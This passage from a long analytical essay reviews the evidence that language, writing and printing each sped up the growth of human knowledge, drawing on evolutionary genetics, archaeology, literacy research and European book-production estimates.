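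Bolhuis and colleagues also think that language had little time to evolve. Anatomically modern humans appeared around 200,000 years ago, and the oldest undisputed symbolic objects, pierced shell beads, date from about 100,000 years ago. They treat such objects as the best available sign of language, and exclude stone tools because people can learn to make those by imitation. They argue that Merge must have been in place before modern humans spread out of Africa, since a child from any population can learn any language.

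Finally, they argue that one mutation was enough because most of what language needs already existed. Other mammals may be able to hear the difference between *b* and *p*, for example, and early modern humans already had the vocal tract for speech. The first person with Merge would have had nobody to talk to but would have benefited at once from thinking more complex thoughts. But Bolhuis and colleagues say that language also needed the basic concepts behind words and a way to express what Merge produced, so Merge was not the only thing missing.

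### Does a simple operation need only one mutation?

The linguists Martins and Boeckx (2019) argue in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* that an indivisible operation like Merge need not have evolved in a single step. Merge is a computation, whereas a mutation changes the brain that performs it, and a simple computation may need a complex brain. "Add one", for example, is about as simple as a rule can be, but a brain that counts needs memory, attention and a set of number words. If there is no such thing as half-counting or half-walking on two legs, the same reasoning would make each of these abilities the work of one mutation. Martins and Boeckx know of no new behaviour that came from a single mutation.

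They also suggested that Merge could have evolved in two stages. At first, people might have combined only separate units, such as *bought* and *the book*. Later, they could also have moved a unit from inside a phrase to the front, as English speakers do with *what* in "guess what boys eat". This later ability would have allowed sentences in which the links between words cross. Such sentences occur in Swiss German and take more memory to follow.

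In their reply, *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) agreed that a trait with a simple description did not generally evolve in few steps, and that many steps came before Merge. But they rejected the two stages. They argued that combining only separate units is Merge with an added restriction, and so is combining a phrase only with something inside it. Evolving both restricted versions and then Merge itself would take more steps to reach the same result, and they saw no evidence that this had happened.

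This is a good answer to the two-stage proposal, but it doesn't show that a single operation must have come from a single mutation. It also assumes that Merge has no parts. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* disputes this, arguing that "Merge" just means "combine", and that working on two units at a time, reusing the output and moving words are separable properties. If so, early speakers could have had something like half of Merge, which let them join *brown* to *cow* but not put the pair into a longer phrase.

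### One huge mutation or several medium ones

Another reply accepts every premise and checks the arithmetic. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, asked whether a short window really favours a single mutation. For one mutation to explain language, it had to arise and then spread to everyone, so they multiplied two probabilities:

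probability = chance of arising × chance of spreading

Let *s* be the advantage, so that carriers have 1 + s times as many offspring as other people. Most new mutations disappear by bad luck, even useful ones. When a mutation starts with one carrier, and the population is not tiny, the formula that de Boer and colleagues used comes to about

chance of spreading = 1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

Large advantages are much rarer than small ones. De Boer and colleagues assumed that a useful mutation raises the number of offspring by one-thirtieth on average, and that the share of useful mutations that raise it by at least a fraction *s* is e^(−30s).

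| Advantage | Share of useful mutations at least this large | Chance that one of this size spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 1 in 8,100 | 23% |
| 100% | 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring is about five times as likely to spread as one that increases it by 10 per cent, but about 500 billion times less likely to arise. The smaller mutation is therefore about 100 billion times as likely to both arise and spread.

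A doubling takes more than one small mutation, so De Boer and colleagues simulated populations that gained random improvements until the total reached 100 per cent. Their formulas give an average gain of about 6.5 per cent, so a population would need around 16 improvements. Nearly every run included at least one improvement of 10 to 40 per cent. The most likely history therefore had a moderate number of steps, some quite large.

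A window of 100,000 years does not rule this out either. In a group of 1,500 people, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage would take about 84 generations, or 2,100 years, to spread from one copy to half of all copies, and several variants can spread at once. Even a mutation that doubled the number of offspring would take about 12 generations to reach half of all copies, so a change that was sudden on a geological timescale would still have been gradual for the people living through it.

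The calculation's weak point is the figure of one-thirtieth, which de Boer and colleagues based on a small set of measurements in viruses. The data gave averages between 1/53 and 1/37, and they rounded up to avoid biasing the calculation against large mutations. But nobody knows how well viruses represent people. If useful mutations in human ancestors had raised the number of offspring by 20 per cent on average, about one in 150 would have doubled it, and a single step would no longer look absurd.

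The simulation also assumes that every improvement is useful by itself, which Berwick and Chomsky deny for Merge. It therefore defeats their argument that there was too little time for gradual evolution, but not their claim that Merge has no useful halfway stage, although the dates no longer support that claim.

De Boer and colleagues also found that a mutation, whether small or large, is far less likely to spread if it helps only when other people share it, because its first carrier gets little or no advantage. This is a problem for the view that language evolved for communication. But people can learn a new word or gesture from a neighbour without any change in their genes, so early communication could have begun before such a mutation spread.

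### Older parts and new languages

Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025) give this kind of learning a central role in *What enables human language?* They treat language as a combination of abilities with separate histories, including learning new sounds, finding structure in signals and wanting to share information. Biological evolution prepared people to learn languages, and generations of learners then gave the languages their structure. Arnon and colleagues call explanations based on one decisive mutation "untenable in light of modern biology".

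Some of the biology that language depends on is very old. In one family, a change to a single letter of a gene called FOXP2 left half the relatives across three generations with a severe speech disorder. Birds, reptiles and fish also have versions of this gene. When researchers reduced its activity in part of a young zebra finch's brain, the bird had trouble learning its song. In the human line, the gene's protein changed in two places between 6 million and 600,000 years ago, before modern humans separated from Neanderthals.

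Other parts of language can appear quickly. In Nicaragua in the 1980s, deaf people who had each relied on home-made gestures came together for the first time, and a new sign language developed among them. To describe a ball bouncing down a hill, the earliest signers typically showed the bouncing and the descent in one movement. Later groups, who learned from them, tended to use a separate sign for each and could recombine the signs. Arnon and colleagues report the same trend in experiments in which volunteers learned silent gestures from one another in a chain.

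Even baboons, which do not naturally pass on a communication system, produced more orderly visual patterns when experimenters rewarded each animal for copying the previous one's output. So repeated learning can create structure that nobody designed.

The Nicaraguan signers' language shows that language can change suddenly without a sudden change in genes. Human ancestors could have evolved the ability to learn a structured language over hundreds of thousands of years, and a community could then have developed one within a few generations. The Nicaraguan case can't show how long the brain took to evolve, because the signers already had modern brains.

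### Codes that need a reader

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) single out language for a different reason. They want to explain why astronomers see no sign of technological societies elsewhere in the universe. They suggest that life rarely gets past two "coding thresholds", the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language. The term comes from the microbiologist Carl Woese, who used it for the point at which genetic sequences came to stand for protein sequences.

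These thresholds are hard to cross, they argue, because a code and its interpreter must arise together. A cell needs molecular machinery to read its genes, and those genes contain the instructions for building the machinery. Similarly, words are useless unless listeners understand them, and listeners learn to understand them from people who already speak.

Prokopenko and colleagues set three conditions for such a threshold. Symbols must stand for things by convention, something must turn the symbols into action, and the symbols must help to build or maintain whatever interprets them. If C is the code and I the interpreter, then

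I = f(C) and C = g(I)

A population has crossed the threshold when it has a code and an interpreter that satisfy both equations and continue to sustain each other.

Prokopenko and colleagues use the Stag Hunt model to explain why populations might fail to develop language. Suppose that two people who hunt a stag together get four meals each, someone who tries it alone gets nothing, and anyone can catch a hare worth three meals. Hunting stags is the better choice only if more than three-quarters of the other hunters do the same. Below that share, people give up on stags, and above it, everyone joins in. New signals are similarly worth using only if enough people understand them. Prokopenko and colleagues think that language and cooperation each depended on the other. If so, a small setback in either could have stopped a population from developing language.

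Much of this is conjecture. The three conditions are a definition, and the equations restate it without predicting when a population will meet it. The tipping share in the Stag Hunt is a standard result, but the claim that language and cooperation together formed such a narrow path is a hypothesis. Prokopenko and colleagues say their analysis is not a detailed simulation of how language evolved, and acknowledge that they are generalising from a single history of life.

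Crossing a coding threshold need not be sudden, either. They expect a long period of gradual change, then an abrupt widening of what can evolve. But the accumulation rate may not jump when the range of possibilities widens, since people may take a very long time to make use of it.

They class writing as a "secondary externalization" rather than a threshold. It makes language more durable and accurate but doesn't create a new code in their sense. Societies without writing had already kept laws and histories for generations through teaching and ritual repetition. If this is right, there have been two such thresholds, genes and language, and writing is a major improvement to language.

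### How old is language?

Testing whether language sped anything up requires a rough date for it. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, estimated one from the family tree of living people. The earliest split in that tree separates the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from those of everyone else. Both branches have full language, so the capacity for it probably existed before the split. Miyagawa and colleagues used 15 genetic studies to date the split to about 135,000 years ago.

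The 135,000-year figure is a latest date for the capacity, which could be much older. It is also imprecise, because the ranges in the 15 studies run from 53,000 to 210,000 years. The argument also assumes that the relevant genes did not cross between the branches after the split. If people from the two branches later had children together, a useful variant could have passed from one to the other, and the capacity could be younger than 135,000 years.

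People may also have had a capacity for language before they communicated with it. Miyagawa and colleagues cite the linguist Huybregts, who thinks that language was at first only an internal system of thought. Such a system passes no information to anyone else. So even if Berwick and Chomsky are right about a single mutation, on Huybregts's view it changed how one person thought, and language became a new channel only when people began to share their thoughts.

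*What is human language, when did it evolve* gives an older estimate for the language capacity, 150,000 to 200,000 years or more, because all human groups have language and descend from people who lived then. It also argues that a genetic change 40,000 years ago, at the time of the European burst of art, is unlikely to be the origin of language, because people had spread from Africa to other parts of the world by about 70,000 years ago and their descendants have language too.

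Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, trace language back about half a million years, to before modern humans and Neanderthals separated. They argue from linguistics, genetics, fossils and archaeology that Neanderthals had something like modern speech. Bolhuis and colleagues doubt two of the best-known pieces of evidence for this. Neanderthals had the modern human form of FOXP2, but FOXP2 is only one of many genes that language needs. A Neanderthal throat bone from Kebara in Israel closely resembles a modern one, but the ability to make speech sounds doesn't prove that anyone used them for language.

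The oldest of these dates comes from toolmaking. Oldowan tools changed little for about 700,000 years, until Acheulean tools, such as carefully shaped hand-axes, appeared around 1.7 million years ago. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) suggest that this change required teaching and possibly a protolanguage, a simple set of words or gestures with little grammar. Key describes brain scans that offer some support by showing that making Acheulean tools activates regions closely linked to language.

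Bolhuis and colleagues reply that a sequence of movements is more like the letters of the alphabet, which merely follow one another, than like the words of a sentence. *The mystery of language evolution* goes further in claiming that stone tools reveal nothing about grammar. But a protolanguage with little grammar could still have made teaching easier, so this objection applies better to full language than to the protolanguage Morgan and colleagues have in mind.

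### Teaching toolmaking with and without speech

Morgan and colleagues based their suggestion on an experiment that provides some of the most direct evidence of what speech adds to passing on a skill. They had 184 students at the University of St Andrews learn to strike sharp flakes from flint. A trained experimenter taught the first person in each chain, who taught the second, and so on for up to five or ten people. Learners had five minutes with their teacher and then up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as they could.

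The chains differed in how people could learn. In some, learners saw only the flakes their teacher made, while in others they watched the teacher work. In the remaining chains, the teacher could also slow down and adjust the learner's grip, or use any gesture, or speak as well. The researchers paid people according to their results, and teachers partly according to how well their pupils did. They ran six chains for each method and collected more than 6,000 pieces of flint. The table gives their estimates for the first learner in a chain.

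| What the learner had | Total quality of flakes | Usable flakes | Chance that a blow made a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes only | 13.0 | 15.8 | 3% |
| A teacher to watch | 15.7 | 18.3 | 4% |
| Hands-on help | 15.4 | 19.6 | 6% |
| Gestures | 19.8 | 21.7 | 7% |
| Gestures and speech | 23.6 | 25.2 | 10% |

Pupils who only watched did not clearly do better than those who saw only the finished flakes. Speech nearly doubled total quality compared with seeing only the finished flakes, but raised it only about a fifth above the level reached with gestures. Morgan and colleagues think speech helped because people could name things that are hard to see in a fast blow, such as the angle of the edge. Names also divide a task into parts, which makes it easier for a pupil to teach the next person.

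These gains all faded along the chains, and by the fifth person performance was similar whichever method people had used. Speakers kept passing on advice about the edge of the stone but soon lost what they had learned about its angle. Morgan and colleagues blame the decline on the five-minute lessons, since real apprenticeships in stoneworking take years. They expect more time would at first have widened the differences between methods, but they can't rule out that all the groups would eventually have reached the same level.

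The advantage of speech over gesture is also uncertain. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* objects that each method had only six to eight trials in which a trained tutor taught a learner, and that speech was not significantly better than gesture. The uncertainty ranges for gesture and speech overlap on all six measures used by Morgan and colleagues, who nevertheless see strong evidence for speech when they take the measures together. An earlier experiment by Ohnuma, Aoki and Akazawa compared speech with gesture for the harder Levallois technique and found no difference, but it recorded only whether each person succeeded or failed. *Teaching to make stone tools* (Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera, 2017) compared imitation, gesture and speech among 30 beginners and also concluded that the evidence supports a link between toolmaking and the origins of language.

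All these learners were modern people who had spoken since childhood and could think in words even when silent. An ancestor without language might have learned much less from watching, or might have been better at it than a student used to instructions. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* suggests that improvements in memory, reasoning and coordination could explain much of the slow change in the earliest tools. If so, the long Oldowan standstill is weak evidence that poor teaching held toolmakers back.

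The experiment measured how well a skill survives transmission. Nobody in it had to invent anything, so it can't show how much speech raised the accumulation rate. In the threshold model from the study of cumulative culture, the same modest help with teaching could produce either a one-off gain or a lasting jump in that rate, depending on where a population starts. Suppose speech adds 0.05 to f + b, the fidelity plus the discoveries that build on existing knowledge, in a band that makes ten discoveries from scratch each generation. If f + b was 0.90, the band's stock of knowledge rises from 100 things to 200 and stops. If it was 0.98, the stock had levelled off at 500 and now grows without limit, eventually doubling about every 590 years.

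### Comparing the dates with the tools

By about 600,000 years ago, tools had become more complex than those chimpanzees or untrained people can make. Symbolic objects became common in Africa from about 100,000 years ago. Which of these changes language could have caused depends on when language arose.

| Possible date for language | Basis | What the tools and objects show |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million years ago, as a protolanguage | Morgan and colleagues, from Acheulean tools | Only slightly more complex tools for the next million years |
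| About 500,000 years ago | Dediu and Levinson, from similarities with Neanderthals | Complex toolmaking already under way, with slow growth afterwards |
| At least 135,000 years ago | Miyagawa and colleagues, from genetic splits | Tools long since complex; symbolic objects common about 35,000 years later |
| About 100,000 years ago | Bolhuis and colleagues, from symbolic objects | Symbolic objects at the same time |

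If language is only as old as *Homo sapiens*, it came too late to start cumulative toolmaking but could still have sped it up. Miyagawa and colleagues similarly propose that language was the trigger that accelerated and consolidated changes already in progress. They think this explains the 35,000 years between their date for the capacity for language and the spread of symbolic behaviour.

But 35,000 years is 1,400 generations, long enough for other causes, such as larger or better-connected populations, to have produced the same result. The delay might also have been longer, because the capacity for language may be older than 135,000 years, or shorter, if people began to speak long after they were able to.

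An origin half a million years ago fits the rise in tool complexity better, but an abrupt rise in accumulation much worse. People would have had language for some 400,000 years before symbolic objects became common, and in that time their tools grew more complex only very slowly. If a protolanguage goes back 1.7 million years and grew more complex in small stages, there may be no single point for comparing the rates before and after language.

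Only the youngest proposed date allows language to have had a quick effect. But Bolhuis and colleagues inferred that date from the beads and engravings that are supposed to show the effect, so the close timing isn't evidence that the effect was quick.

Language may have had its largest effect on knowledge that leaves no archaeological trace. Such knowledge could have increased greatly and quickly at any of these dates without any change in stone tools.

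## Writing and printing as stores outside the brain

The third step of the argument is that writing abruptly raised the rate at which people gain and keep new information. *Major Transitions in Technology*, an essay on the writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, is a typical statement of this view. Kelly modelled his list of transitions on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's, counted writing and printing separately, and wrote that writing "vastly accelerated trade, creation of calendars, and laws". The essay contains no figures. But the evidence is much better than it is for language, because archaeologists can date the first written tablets to within a century or two, and historians have estimated how many books Europe produced in each century.

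### What a written record changes

Ptolemy, an astronomer in Alexandria around AD 150, used lunar eclipses that observers in Babylon had recorded in 721 and 720 BC. A clay tablet keeps its numbers without anyone having to repeat them. By word of mouth, the records would have passed through about 35 generations, and if each had passed on 95 per cent correctly, only about 17 per cent would have reached Ptolemy intact.

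Scribes make mistakes too, but readers can compare copies. If two scribes each miscopy one word in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, both will get the same word wrong only about once in 10,000 words. Any other mistake appears as a difference between the copies, and readers can usually tell from a third copy which version is right. People who remember a story differently can also ask a third person, but only while someone who knew the earlier version is alive.

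Writing also removes the limit that memory sets on how much information people can store. By Zheng and Meister's calculation, Hawking's national library holds more than 300 times as much information as one person could take in over a hundred years. A village can divide its knowledge among many people, but unless it keeps that knowledge in writing, it loses some whenever an expert dies without a pupil.

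Better record-keeping can speed up the growth of knowledge only up to a limit. In the threshold model of cumulative culture, a population that keeps 95 per cent of its elders' knowledge and makes six discoveries for every hundred things the elders knew doubles its knowledge about every 70 generations. With perfect records, it would keep everything and double its knowledge about every 12 generations, nearly six times as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come from more discoveries, for instance because readers could combine ideas from people who had never met.

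### Merlin Donald's external memory

The psychologist Merlin Donald built a theory of human evolution around external storage in *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991). Donald thinks human ancestors first learned to communicate by mime and gesture and later by speech, and that both steps required changes in the brain. Then people began to keep symbols outside their heads, at first in images such as cave paintings, which gave them a new kind of memory without further biological change.

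Donald calls a memory trace in the brain an "engram" and an external record an "exogram". An engram fades, and only its owner can recall it. An exogram can be any length and last for centuries, and many people can index, rearrange or correct it. Exograms also help people while they are thinking. Almost everyone who tries to multiply 4,738 by 692 in their head loses track of the partial results, but many schoolchildren can do it on paper.

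The theory explains why writing should matter, but it gives no rates and no sharp starting date. *Early Writing*, by the cognitive archaeologist Karenleigh Overmann, makes the starting date even less clear by treating reading as a plausible case of thinking that takes place partly outside the brain. Written numbers do the same job as the counters that came before them, so using counters was probably also a case of such thinking.

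### From clay tokens to hymns

The oldest known writing system came out of accounting in Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq.

| Approximate date | What people in the region used |
|---|---|
| 8500 BC | Simple clay tokens for counting goods |
| 3500 BC | More complex tokens, and clay envelopes to hold them |
| 3400 BC | Tablets with numbers only |
| 3350–3000 BC | Proto-cuneiform, with hundreds of signs as well as numbers |
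| 2600–2500 BC | The first known hymns and wise sayings |

The dates for tokens, envelopes and numerical tablets come from *Visible Language* (2010), an exhibition catalogue from the Oriental Institute in Chicago. The best-known explanation of how one step led to the next comes from the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat, whose article *The Evolution of Writing* (2014) traces writing back to tokens. In her account, an official recorded seven jars of oil by sealing seven tokens inside a hollow clay ball. Nobody could check the contents without breaking the ball, so officials began pressing the tokens into its soft surface before sealing them in. The marks made the tokens unnecessary, so a flat tablet with the same marks could replace the ball.

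Tokens explain the signs for numbers better than they explain other signs. *Seals and signs* (Kelley, Cartolano and Ferrara, 2024) says that researchers can rarely show a link between a token and a non-numerical sign. The paper identifies some likely models for signs in the pictures on seals, which officials rolled over wet clay to mark goods. A fringed cloth and a jar in a net, for instance, appear on seals before writing and then as proto-cuneiform signs. But researchers dispute or cannot identify what more than half of the about 800 proto-cuneiform signs depict.

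Christopher Woods, the Sumerologist who wrote the catalogue's introduction, explains that early scripts covered only a few subjects and relied on readers who already knew the context. The first scribes were not trying to write down speech, and scribes came to represent sounds partly through puns. Stephen Robertson's *B C, Before Computers* (2020) gives an English equivalent, in which a picture of the sun stands for the word "son". A scribe who splits longer words into syllables and draws a picture for each can write almost anything.

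How suddenly writing appeared depends on which stage of its development is considered. Many signs had long histories as symbols, but Woods thinks people combined them into a system more or less at once, with the main principles in place from the beginning. Literature came about 700 years, or 28 generations, later. In between, scribes mostly recorded goods and labour, and also wrote word lists for training. The people of Uruk, where the earliest tablets were found, threw many of them away, so those records added nothing to the lasting stock of information.

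### States without writing, and writing without readers

Woods counts four independent inventions of writing: in Mesopotamia and Egypt towards the end of the fourth millennium BC, in China by about 1200 BC, and in Mesoamerica by the middle of the first millennium BC. Scholars once thought that writing began only in Mesopotamia and that the idea spread from there. The earliest Chinese texts record questions that the royal court put to the gods, and the earliest Mesoamerican ones commemorate events. People may also have kept accounts on bamboo or bark, but nobody can check because any such records would have rotted.

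People invented writing at least four times, so it was probably not a lucky accident. The order of events suggests that large, complicated societies led to writing rather than the other way around. The Maya built monuments several centuries before the first Maya texts. In Mesopotamia, writing appeared just as the institutions that had produced it were collapsing.

Large states could also function without writing. The Inca governed millions of people using khipus, which are sets of knotted cords. On most of the cords that scholars can read, the type and position of the knots represent a number in base ten. Khipus stored information outside the brain, but nobody has shown that they recorded speech.

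A society can also lose its script, and writing protects knowledge only as long as somebody learns to read it. Palace officials in Greece and Crete kept accounts in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek. When the palaces fell around 1200 BC, nobody else needed such accounts and the script disappeared. Archaeologists have found no Greek writing from the next 16 or so generations, until inscriptions appear around 800 BC in an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians. Linear B stayed unreadable until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

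For most of history, very few people could read and write. The historian William Harris concluded in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that more than 90 per cent of people in the Roman Empire could not. By common estimates, only about one adult in eight worldwide was literate in 1820, and literate adults became a majority only around the middle of the twentieth century, some 5,000 years, or 200 generations, after the first written tablets.

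### Did literacy change how people think?

Writing may also have sped up discovery by making people better at reasoning. The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963) that alphabetic writing helped the ancient Greeks to separate myth from history and to develop logic. They thought that people in a society without writing adjust their accounts of the past to suit the present without noticing. For example, around 1900, British officials in what is now northern Ghana recorded a tradition that the founder of the Gonja state had seven sons, who ruled its seven divisions. Two of the divisions later disappeared. When researchers recorded the tradition again sixty years later, the founder had five sons, and only the earlier written record revealed the change.

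Walter Ong argued in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that writing transformed human consciousness. He relied partly on interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria had conducted in Soviet Central Asia in the 1930s. Luria showed people a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which three belonged together. People who couldn't read often refused to leave out the log, because the tools would be useless without it, while people with some education grouped the tools. But those who could read had usually learned in classes, so they might have picked up the habit of sorting things into abstract categories from their teachers rather than from reading.

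The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling among the Vai of Liberia, and published the results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai had invented their own script in the nineteenth century, with a sign for each syllable. They learned it from friends and relatives, outside school, and used it for letters and accounts. Some Vai also learned Arabic in Qur'anic schools or English in Western-style ones. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who could not read, people who read only Vai, people who read Arabic and people who had been to an English school. They gave several hundred adults tests of sorting, memory and logic.

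Reading Vai made no general difference. English schooling helped on several tests, most consistently when people had to explain their answers. The other effects were narrow and matched what people did with each script. Vai readers, who were used to writing letters to people elsewhere, gave clearer instructions for a board game to someone who couldn't see the game. They were also better at understanding sentences that an experimenter spoke slowly, one syllable at a time. People who had memorised the Qur'an did well at recalling a list that grew one word at a time.

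This is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read is enough to make a person more logical. It is weaker evidence about whole societies, because the Vai had no large libraries or scientific literature in their script. Goody and Watt's point about Gonja also still holds, since people can find a contradiction by comparing two records made sixty years apart, even if they think like everyone else. Overmann, in *Beyond Writing*, suggests that literacy developed gradually, as repeated writing changed scribes' brain activity and scribes made the script fit the language better. In this account, the process started only once there was a demand for writing as large as a state bureaucracy's. That makes a sudden change in thinking around 3300 BC unlikely.

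### Size and record-keeping in 285 societies

Historians can also look for the effects of writing by comparing many societies. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) did this in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, using Seshat, a database that describes past societies century by century. Their sample covered 285 societies in 30 regions, from Neolithic villages to empires. They reduced 51 features to nine scores, including population, territory, writing, types of text and money.

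Nearly all the scores rise together, so one overall measure of complexity accounts for 77 per cent of the differences between societies. Shin and colleagues also examined a second measure, which accounts for another 6 per cent. It is high when a society has more writing, texts and money than its size would suggest, and low when a society is large but has little of these. They found that the average of this second measure fell, then rose, then fell again as overall complexity increased.

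They interpret this as three stages. Small societies mostly grow in size until they reach a "Scale Threshold", where further growth becomes harder without better records and money. They then mostly improve those until they pass an "Information Threshold", after which they mostly grow in size again. The sample contains no small societies with sophisticated information processing. If this interpretation is right, writing was both a response to size and a condition for further growth.

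The thresholds are less firm than their names suggest. Shin and colleagues call them "elastic and porous" and found them mainly by looking at graphs. Their own examples don't always fit. The Inca crossed the Information Threshold with a very low score for information, and the Kansai region of Japan had crossed it by AD 500, about a century before the date they give for its adoption of a Chinese-style script. The sample also leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs. The return to growth in size could be partly an artefact, because a society with the highest possible scores for writing and money can only gain in size. They also say that societies may look alike in the last stage because their scores have reached the maximum.

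Missing evidence is a problem for any study of this kind. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues retracted a 2019 Seshat paper on belief in moralising gods after Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that its conclusion depended on treating missing evidence as proof that the belief was absent. Shin and colleagues instead filled gaps with statistical estimates, but these cannot recover a script that people wrote only on perishable material such as bark.

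Even a perfect database would not settle the third step of the argument, because the scores describe how a society was organised. A state can issue more coins and tax receipts without learning anything new about metals or medicine.

### Which measure jumped with writing?

Writing clearly raised the possible stock, one of the four measures, because people could now store more than they could remember. It also let one text reach many readers, but so few people could read that the total transmission rate may hardly have changed for thousands of years. Nobody has measured the accumulation rate before and after writing, so writing fails the first two questions of the five-part test, which are whether there is evidence that this rate rose and how much it rose.

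How long the change to writing took depends on the starting and finishing points. People went from clay envelopes to the first script in 200 or 300 years, or about ten generations, but took 200 generations to reach a literate majority. We can't express either figure as a share of the earlier doubling time, because nobody knows how fast knowledge was doubling before writing. The change lasted in Mesopotamia, where the latest dated cuneiform text is from AD 75, more than three thousand years after the first.

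Of the proposed jumps, the one attributed to writing is the hardest to distinguish from an artifact of the method. Laws, star lists and stories enter the record only when somebody writes them down, however old they are. Knowledge would therefore appear to surge with the first texts even if people were learning no faster than before.

### A thousand years of book production

Printing is easier to test because figures exist from before and after it. Printers in East Asia had used carved wooden blocks since the Tang dynasty, and Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimated how many manuscripts and printed books western Europe produced over thirteen centuries. The table shows their figures, rounded, as given in Tentotwo (2011), *European Output of Printed Books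 ca. 1450–1800*, a chart made for Wikipedia. The last column compares each century's total with the previous century's.

| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14,000 | | |
| 7th | 11,000 | | × 0.8 |
| 8th | 44,000 | | × 4.1 |
| 9th | 202,000 | | × 4.6 |
| 10th | 136,000 | | × 0.7 |
| 11th | 212,000 | | × 1.6 |
| 12th | 769,000 | | × 3.6 |
| 13th | 1.8 million | | × 2.3 |
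| 14th | 2.7 million | | × 1.6 |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million | × 6.4 |
| 16th | | 217 million | × 12.4 |
| 17th | | 532 million | × 2.4 |
| 18th | | 984 million | × 1.8 |

The first printers made more books in less than fifty years than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. According to Buringh and Van Zanden, as quoted by Our World in Data, western Europe was producing about 3 million books a year by 1550, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century.

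Printing raised the number of books made each year to a new level, after which output grew at close to its earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculated that output doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years after it, but the 43-year figure is an average that includes the first burst. Between the sixteenth century and the eighteenth, output rose about four and a half times, so it doubled roughly every 92 years, close to the medieval pace.

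The burst easily passes the test for size. Average yearly output rose more than fortyfold, from about 50,000 manuscripts in the fifteenth century to 2.2 million printed books in the sixteenth, while the earlier trend would have roughly doubled it. Most of the increase took about a century, which is four generations and about one doubling time at the earlier rate. Someone born in 1450 could have seen much of it. Output also remained at the new level afterward.

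The figures before and after 1450 come from different methods, however, so comparing them requires caution. For manuscripts, Buringh and Van Zanden started with a sample of surviving manuscripts and applied large corrections for gaps in place and time. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed number of copies. They made no allowance for printed books that had vanished completely, and Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* reports that they regard their figures as low. An error by a factor of a few in the manuscript totals would change the size of the burst but not remove it.

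A burst can also happen without a new channel. Book output rose more than fourfold in both the eighth and the ninth centuries, when scribes were still copying by hand. Buringh and Van Zanden found that monasteries mattered most for early book production, and universities and lay readers later on. AI Impacts reports that the numbers of monasteries and universities and the growth of towns together explain almost 60 per cent of the medieval variation in books per person. After 1450, the main causes of growth were probably cheaper books and more readers.

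The number of readers is uncertain. According to Our World in Data, Buringh and Van Zanden estimated literacy from the number of books people bought, after allowing for prices. Their literacy figures therefore aren't independent evidence for why people bought more books.

### Did more books mean more knowledge?

A thousand copies of one Bible add a thousand to the book total but only one item to the stock of recorded information. Books per year therefore measure transmission, and by that measure printing caused a jump.

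The number of editions is closer to a measure of accumulation. Buringh and Van Zanden assumed that the average print run grew from about 500 copies in 1500 to 1,000 in 1800. Dividing their total copies for each century by the run expected at mid-century gives very roughly 370,000 editions in the sixteenth century and 1.1 million in the eighteenth. This threefold rise over two hundred years is steady growth, far slower than the first burst. These figures still overstate the number of new works because they include new editions of old books, and there is no matching count of new works from the age of manuscripts.

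Printing could also have helped people make discoveries by making it easier to learn what others knew. Book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500 (Dittmar 2011, *Information Technology and Economic Change*). The scholar Thomas Platter described lectures in the early 1500s at which nobody had a printed book, so the teacher first had to dictate the text. With cheap printed copies, teachers and students could spend that time on other work.

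Dittmar looked for economic effects of printing by comparing European cities. About 200 of more than 1,000 had a press by 1500, and between 1500 and 1600 these grew 60 per cent faster than otherwise similar cities, though they had not been growing faster before. Printers might still have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also used each city's distance from Mainz, where only a few men knew the technique at first and from which presses spread outwards. Cities closer to Mainz tended to print earlier and grew much faster afterwards, but distance did not predict how fast cities had grown before printing.

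One likely reason is that merchants learned from books. Printers issued hundreds of handbooks on arithmetic, bookkeeping and trade between 1480 and 1550, and ports with presses gained the most. The benefits stayed local because books were expensive to move. Transporting and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

Faster city growth is only indirect evidence about knowledge. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of the time, so cities grew by attracting migrants. A city with a press may have drawn people away from cities without one. Economists have found no matching rise in productivity or income per person across whole economies. Some valuable knowledge also went unprinted for decades. The earliest known published instructions for casting movable type date from 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg's first press.

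Printing probably made knowledge accumulate faster, since more people could build on more of what others had found. But the jump that has been measured is in the number of copies, and nobody has a ratio comparing how fast new knowledge accumulated before and after 1450.

### Digital storage

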